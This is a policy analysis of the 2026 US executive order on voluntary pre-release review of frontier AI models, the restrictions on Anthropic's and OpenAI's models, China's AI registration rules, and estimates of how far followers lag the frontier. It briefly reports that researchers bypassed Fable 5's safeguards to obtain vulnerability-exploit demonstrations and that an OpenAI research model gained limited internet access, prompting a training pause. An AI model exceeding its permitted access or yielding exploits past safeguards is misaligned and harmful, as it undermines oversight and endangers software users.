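President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and how mandatory its review programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose trusted partners to receive the model early.

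The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Trump added a disclaimer that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public usually gets it later. Ordinary customers can therefore wait more than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

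### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions for everyone.

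Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration.

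Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government had the Amazon report and could easily have repeated the test. Nobody seems to have disputed the finding. If it is right, the order took a leading model off the market while the ability that had triggered the order remained freely available in other models, one of which could be downloaded. Officials may have worried more about what a better method could unlock, since Anthropic said the underlying model was the best at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

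Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios calls this the first such request before an American model's release. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* adds that the list was secret and that other organisations had no way to apply.

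The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Officials cleared a broad launch late on 7 July, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, ending the limit, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

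| Model | Restriction | Length | Rivals still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline for everyone, 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline for everyone, 12 to 26 June, then back for selected US organisations | 14 days fully offline | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved companies only, 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.7, and Fable 5 from 1 July |

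Over 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The two cases are a small test of the earlier arithmetic for release dates. OpenAI was ready to launch 17 days after Anthropic, so without government action Fable 5 would have had 17 days on the market before GPT-5.6 arrived. It had 11, three in June and eight in July, which matches *L* + *D2* − *D1* (17 + 13 − 19). Anthropic lost six days of its head start, and both companies lost sales.

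The models that officials held back were also the strongest. On the coding test TerminalBench 2.1, GPT-5.6 scored 91.9 per cent in its most powerful mode and Mythos 5 scored 88.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stayed available throughout, scored 70.7. One test is a rough guide, but a source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were choosing models by capability, which affects the leading developer first.

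This resembles the record of medical devices, where the first product of a new kind waited longest because the regulator had not settled how to judge it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, who formerly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, complained that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to satisfy it. Anthropic wrote that governments and developers had no agreed way to rate the severity of a breach of a model's safeguards, and it has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If officials adopt one, later applicants will benefit from the trouble Anthropic had in June.

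Relations with the government may also have affected the delays. OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and agreed to their request. Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Ball could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. There are only two cases, and one involved a product already on sale, so the six-day difference between the delays can't show whether relations with the government mattered.

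### Was this a licence?

The administration denies that the arrangement was licensing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later cooperation was voluntary in name only. Policy analyst Adam Thierer also calls the arrangement de facto licensing.

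The critics are right about the practical effect on OpenAI. It had planned an open launch for 26 June, and the government had just forced a rival's model off the market. OpenAI could legally have refused, but few companies in its position would have. The system lacked the limits that a proper licence places on a regulator, such as published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use this freedom to hold up one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which he had invested. If that happened, delays would depend on political connections and would not necessarily fall on the technical leader.

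### What a few weeks cost the leader

Ball's best-known argument against the restrictions is that a frontier model has a short commercial life. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball writes that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

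In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products during the 127 days when GPT-5 was its leading model (7 August to 11 December 2025), and had about $2 billion left after paying for the computing power to run them. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of that launch.

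So OpenAI recovered about 40 per cent of that research spending while GPT-5 was its best model, which fits Ball's description well. If profit came in evenly, these delays would have cost:

| Delay | Share of the 127 days | Profit after computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as for GPT-5.6 | 10% | $0.2 billion |
| 30 days, the most the June order allows | 24% | $0.5 billion |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 71% | $1.4 billion |

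The real losses would be smaller than $2 billion, because much of that money came from people who would have kept paying for OpenAI's older models during a delay. GPT-5 would also have stayed competitive for longer if officials had delayed competitors' next models equally. The cost Ball describes is therefore greatest for a leader whose rivals don't face review.

Even if the 13-day delay had cost OpenAI the full $0.2 billion, that would have been 4 per cent of what the company had spent on research in the previous four months. A company that can raise money from investors would hardly slow its next training run because of a cost that size.

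Ball's second argument, which matters more for the frontier, is that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell American AI worldwide. Nobody, on this argument, would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers. Permanent restrictions of the kind OpenAI faced for two weeks could therefore reduce the supply of chips for future training. The June restrictions ended too soon to have this effect. OpenAI objected to them mainly as a precedent, writing at the launch that such a process should not become the long-term default.

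### A rulebook that only some companies have read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline for the review framework, and that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but did not describe its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August, and those present agreed to it. It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

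Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials reportedly asked developers to submit models as close to launch as possible. That makes the tests more realistic, but the review can't overlap with much of the development work.

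In September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, objected to the secrecy in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that it may lead to regulatory capture and entrench the largest labs' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the discussions.

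Ball expects the reviews to hurt the leader, and the coalition expects them to help the largest companies. Both could be right, because a leader can lose sales to an exempt rival and still be better prepared for review than a newcomer. But the coalition's case is so far a prediction. The models that officials are known to have delayed in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an entrant without a state-of-the-art model has no model to submit for review.

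A follower about to reach the state of the art has more reason to worry than the leading companies, which have been through the process and are adapting to it. The follower can't tell whether its next model will be covered, what officials will test or how long to allow. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman predicted a much smoother review next time, after OpenAI made "many changes" during the review of GPT-5.6. Anthropic has promised dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for government testing. Publishing the framework would help a small company prepare, but it would still find those commitments hard to match.

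The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Nolan notes that having fewer regulatory obstacles could help companies trying to catch up. The exemption makes little difference to Chinese developers, which were unlikely to volunteer for an American security review, but it leaves their models free to compete during the weeks when a leading American developer is waiting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the arrangement could help Chinese open-source companies.

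Some open-weight developers see the exemption as a handicap and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A hospital or bank might well prefer them, but a software start-up looking for a cheap model to modify probably would not. The exemption could also be temporary in practice, because the administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and making American companies that host them liable for security breaches.

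On 29 September Trump signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord, with leaders of the big AI companies, including Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord's four voluntary steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to study the auditors' reports.

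The Accord doesn't require developers to wait before they proceed. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day never to stifle AI, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead while the companies regulate themselves. Some signatories were already doing part of what it asks. The text suggests that Congress might later turn the steps into law. In that case, an auditor and a new committee would be a fixed cost that a start-up would notice far more than Google, and the leading models would advance at the same pace.

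### Release slowed, but did development?

Anthropic and OpenAI had finished their models before the government acted, so the restrictions could directly slow development only if the companies' own researchers lost access too.

There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. The export controls applied to its own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball 2026) mentions accounts that the company stopped all internal use of the model in case one of those employees gained access. Anthropic's description of the episode doesn't mention internal use, so this remains uncertain. If the accounts are correct, the harm was still probably small. Researchers could go back to Opus 4.8 for 19 days, and if AI roughly doubles the speed of their work, even having no AI would have set them back by less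 than ten days.

The episode also took up staff time. Anthropic had to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. This work presumably fell mainly on the safeguards team, which Anthropic had doubled in the month before launch by moving people from other teams.

The August framework could have a larger effect. Nolan reports that during the 30-day review companies would keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed logs, and relays Axios' account that employees would have limited access to them. If those limits applied to the copy the developer uses for research, the review would also pause internal use. Stopping development for 30 days in each six-month cycle would reduce the number of model generations per year by about 14 per cent. If researchers could work at half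 speed without the model, the reduction would be about 8 per cent. But the limits may apply only to the copy that officials are testing, in which case development would continue normally. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether the review would slow the leading labs.

OpenAI's own decisions interrupted development more clearly than anything the government did. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause. From 20 September to 1 October the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The government had only delayed the sale of a finished model, GPT-5.6, by 13 days, whereas this 11-day pause stopped work on future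 models.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company's own standards therefore stopped the release of this model, while the government's review had only delayed GPT-5.6.

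Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". This restraint was voluntary, and it followed embarrassing failures at OpenAI. Still, the pause suggests that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without obvious commercial damage. A government that required every leading lab to do the same would affect the frontier more than the June restrictions did.

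### How China registers AI services

China's system is older, much larger and aimed mostly at content. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

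In practice, Chinese officials test the model and can tell the company to fix it, and the company can't open the service to the public until they are satisfied. This is a release licence by the definitions used for American proposals, although the official Chinese term means something like "filing", which suggests that a company just sends in a form.

Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must show that it has a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it should not answer, but no more than 5 per cent of those that it should. The company must also check samples of its training data.

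These criteria would be a poor test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But they are specific and public, which makes China's system more predictable for applicants than the American reviews of 2026.

The regulator has published running totals of the services it has registered:

| Date | Registered services |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 |
| End of March 2024 | 117 |
| End of 2024 | 302 |
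| End of March 2025 | 346 |
| Start of November 2025 | 611 |

The regulator registered about 20 services a month in 2024 and nearly 40 a month between March and November 2025, so it was clearly not rationing permission as American airline regulators once did. The totals count services, not companies, and one large company may have several. Many services also use a model that someone else developed, so the totals are not evidence that hundreds of companies are training frontier models.

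### Chinese start-ups passed beside the giants

The first group of companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. It included Baidu and ByteDance, two of the country's largest internet companies, and the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. Alibaba, far larger than any of the start-ups, followed on 13 September. Moonshot, which was founded in March 2023 and later developed the Kimi models, opened its chatbot to the public that November.

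Baichuan and Zhipu were unusually strong entrants. Baichuan's founder had already built a well-known search engine company, and Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University. Both probably knew how to deal with officials better than an ordinary start-up. Still, they passed on the same day as Baidu, so a release licence does not automatically keep young companies out.

Baidu moved first and lost the most from the timing. It presented its chatbot on 16 March, weeks ahead of Alibaba and before Baichuan existed, and let some users try it by invitation. It then waited 168 days to open the service fully, and several rivals opened theirs the same day. The final rules did not exist for most of that period, so Baidu was partly waiting for the government to create the approval procedure. By approving the companies as a group, officials removed whatever head start Baidu would have had with the general public.

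Later applicants have described a slower and more confusing process than the 2023 dates suggest. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked other developers what to change and passed on its second attempt, but the process took months. A newcomer without contacts in the industry can't get this kind of advice and has to guess what to change.

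The reported costs come more from labour than from fees. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, far more than the standard's minimum, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer. If writing and checking each test question took ten minutes, the work would take about 3,300 to 11,700 hours and, at a hypothetical $30 an hour, cost $100,000 to $350,000. That is at most 0.35 per cent of the entrant's $100 million budget in the earlier examples, but it would be a serious expense for a company of ten people.

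Most companies of that size don't need to pay it, because China has a cheaper route for services that use an already registered model without changing it. They can register with a local office instead of repeating the full process, and 105 did so in 2024. This route somewhat resembles the shorter application for generic drugs. Local registration helps existing capabilities spread and gives the developers of registered models more customers.

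The Chinese record is thus fairly good evidence that many entrants can obtain a release licence when the tests are published and the costs are modest. However, the totals leave out applicants that failed or gave up, as they do in the studies of approved drugs and devices.

### Why registration says little about the frontier

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a new model, use it for its own research and sell it abroad before registering it in China. Any delay therefore mainly affects Chinese customers.

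The Chinese regulator has also had no frontier developer to slow, because American companies have had the most capable models throughout the period and Chinese registration doesn't apply to them outside China.

Comparing the pace of Chinese and American developers does not isolate the effect of registration, because they also differ in access to advanced chips, in money and in how much they learn from each other's models. DeepSeek's success suggests that registration did not prevent a Chinese entrant from becoming a close follower, but it is unknown how fast the company would have moved without registration.

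China's tests are no more of a burden for a more capable model. A model that reasons better may even recognise forbidden questions more easily. An American licence based on dangerous abilities would burden more capable models more, because officials would have new abilities to examine with each advance, as they did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June.

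## Measurements of how quickly followers catch up

How long a licence could delay the frontier depends partly on how far behind the followers are. Government institutes and private researchers now publish estimates of this lag. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimates range from two to eight months.

### From test scores to months

The usual method is to find when a leader first reached a follower's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the follower's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It scored 51 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude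 Fable 5, scored 60.

This method needs a single score for each model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), calculates one by treating models as students and test questions as exam questions of varying difficulty. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. On its ability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time.

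The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro comes closest to the American models on familiar material. It and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one high-school mathematics contest, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

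Developers can train towards public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI accepts that its own index may understate the gap for this reason. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, and that Chinese developers did not differ significantly from the others in this respect.

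A small percentage lead can also correspond to a long delay. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. A few weeks later, CAISI measured an eight-month lag. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

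Even a correct estimate of the lag in months describes the past. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. But it also estimates that the top score has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. A follower may match a model that is only four months old but that the leader has since beaten by a wide margin.

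### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

The leading American labs are close together in capability. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. If progress is 14 points a year, OpenAI was about two months behind Google, and Anthropic was about three and a half months behind Google. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

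Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so tests of open-weight models largely cover the same companies. The main measurements since 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested that model, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested hacking skills.

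| Model | Tests | Months behind | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 | UK AISI |
| Best open-weight models, October 2025 | General index | 3 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects | 8 | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 | CAISI |
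| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Best open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew by a month between October and May, while the British institute's estimate of the hacking gap shrank by two or three months. The longer hacking gap in October comes from a different tester, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

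The best evidence that China had caught up came in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it ranked above Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 13 points above Moonshot's previous model on its general index. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, found that it performed significantly below the newest American models at hacking. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months.

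SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap repeatedly widens when a leading lab makes an important advance, then closes as others work out what it did. If so, a single measurement depends heavily on how recent the last advance was, and a year or two of measurements would be a much safer basis for judging a licence's effect.

### How followers keep up with fewer chips

Followers are much closer in capability than in computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that China's shortage of computing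 power persists.

A follower's own research can make up some of the difference. DeepSeek has invented several ways to save computation, and a shortage of chips gives researchers reason to look for them. However, Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs innovate faster overall, because most research computing is used for experiments, and richer labs can run more of them.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, in some cases with several times less training computation. But a new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leader makes further progress. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods.

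Distillation helps followers much more than the leader, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a smaller one from Alibaba, the smaller model scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80. A much smaller version scored only 29. Such training needs around 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The follower must still do much of its own reinforcement learning.

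The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the American government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

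Epoch AI's analysis gives some support to both sides. Chinese labs need their own chips, engineers and experiments to build a competitive model, but distillation may be the biggest reason they are closer to the frontier than their computing power would suggest. Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking results, which is plausible because American developers restrict such answers and followers would have fewer to copy.

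Theft could close a gap faster than any of these methods, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model at once. The AI Futures Project believes that American labs could not keep out a determined foreign state. It argues that slowing down while improving security might even increase the American lead, since a model that China steals as soon as it is finished gives America no lead.

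### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that this lets more developers afford any given capability (the access effect) and also gives every developer more capability for its money (the performance effect). The biggest spender can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first while older ones spread to followers.

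Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $100 million. If the cost of a given capability falls to a third each year, as in Epoch AI's estimate for better algorithms, the follower can afford to match the leader's current model in 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) without raising its budget. By then the leader can also buy ten times as much with its $1 billion, so it is still ten times ahead.

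Later data mostly support this argument. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Yet every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised a possible exception. If larger training runs stopped yielding much and progress came from new techniques, more companies might reach the frontier, and rules based on training computation would miss some of them. Leading models have indeed stayed on top for much shorter periods since GPT-4, but nearly all of them have come from big American companies.

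Followers are closer to the leader than their spending would lead one to expect. At the growth rates given earlier, effective computation (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows twelvefold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation and equally good algorithms should be about 11 months behind. A lag of four to eight months implies that the leader has only 2.3 to 5.2 times as much effective computation. Distillation could explain the difference, which is about the size of Epoch AI's guess for distillation's effect. Some Chinese companies also have more chips than MiniMax and Zhipu, so the actual gap in computation may be less than tenfold.

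### If American labs stopped

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Both figures are the forecasters' judgement, and they give no calculation for the one-year estimate.

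Together, the figures imply that without new American work to learn from, Chinese labs would take 12 months to make four to eight months of normal progress. In practice they might start quickly and then slow down, because a follower normally learns from a model well ahead of its own and would find less to copy as it approached a leader that had stopped advancing.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Using the figures above, a six-month lag means about 3.5 times less effective computation. If Chinese labs increased their training computation fourfold a year but made no algorithmic progress, they would close that gap in about 11 months. Closing a four-month lag would take about seven months, and an eight-month lag about 14. Chinese labs would surely make some algorithmic progress, which would shorten these times, but chip shortages could prevent them from increasing their computation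 so fast.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a foreign follower kept its usual speed when the leader slowed. If it moves at a fraction *v* of that speed while American labs are stopped, a halt of *a* months delays the frontier by the smaller of *a* and *L*/*v*. With a six-month lead and *v* equal to one half, the limit rises from six months to a year. The table gives the lead left after a halt, in months of normal progress:

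| American labs stop for | Chinese labs at usual speed | Chinese labs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | China 6 months ahead | None |

So American rules could slow Chinese labs without legally binding them. This is the main reason to think a domestic licence might gain more time than the measured lead suggests, and its strength depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from American work.

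### Tracing three licences

#### Only the leader's releases wait

Suppose officials took three months to review each of the leader's models but let other developers release freely. As with any release licence, frontier development would stay roughly on schedule. Customers would get the capability later, unless another American lab released something similar first. That would happen often, since few models have led for more than three months. The leader's public lead would shrink or vanish, but its internal lead would stay the same.

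Chinese labs could not distil the model during the review, but they could distil rival American models. Holding back one company therefore does little to slow foreign followers when other companies are close behind it.

To confirm this, researchers would need to score each model when training finishes and again when the public can use it. The internal trend should continue at about 14 points a year, while the leader's public scores should sit about 3.5 points below it. If researchers had only public scores, they could mistake a release delay for slower development. The government might have the internal results but not publish them. Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI was already withholding results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers.

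#### Every American lab waits

A training licence that stopped all American labs for six months would delay the frontier by six months, unless Chinese labs overtook them first. The order of the American labs would stay roughly the same. Their lead over China would shrink from six months to three if Chinese labs slowed to half speed, and to nothing if they didn't slow at all.

Existing capabilities would reach more customers because American labs would have spare chips to serve them. But if Chinese developers depend on American progress, they would take longer to match the best American model, and downloadable models with that capability would arrive later.

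If the three-month delay instead applied only to releases, the true lead could grow by up to three months, because Chinese labs would wait longer for models they could distil. The gap between the models on sale would stay the same or narrow.

The clearest evidence of a slowdown would be the best internal American scores falling below the trend of 14 points a year. If Chinese scores also rose more slowly, with no new chip shortage to explain it, that would support the AI Futures Project's view that Chinese developers depend on American ones. One model's score would not be enough to show a slowdown, because a six-month halt would put scores only 7 points below the trend, and the margin of error on a single score is often three or four points either way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* detected a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024, but it compared two years of scores on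 each side of that date.

#### Open-weight and foreign models wait too

An American law can cover foreign models by barring companies from offering them in the United States without a licence. This would close the gap left by the August framework, which reportedly exempts open-weight models, and fewer Americans would use Chinese models. But it would not stop Chinese labs from training new ones. The frontier and the lead would change much as they would under the domestic licence, except that Chinese labs would lose some revenue.

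The rule would also do little about models people have already downloaded. UK AISI points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or stop users from removing its safeguards. The best measure of this licence's effect would be the share of American use that goes to unlicensed models, including copies that companies run on their own computers, which counts from online services would miss.

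Delaying Chinese development directly would require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic limits can provide at most a year or so of extra time, but that international limits could provide years and potentially decades. If both countries slowed equally, frontier development would slow while the agreement held, new capabilities would spread later, and neither would gain on the other.

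American and Chinese scores would then flatten together, and the lag in months could mislead. At 14 points a year, a follower 7 points behind needs six months to reach the leader's present score. If everyone's pace halved, a follower still 7 points behind would need a year.
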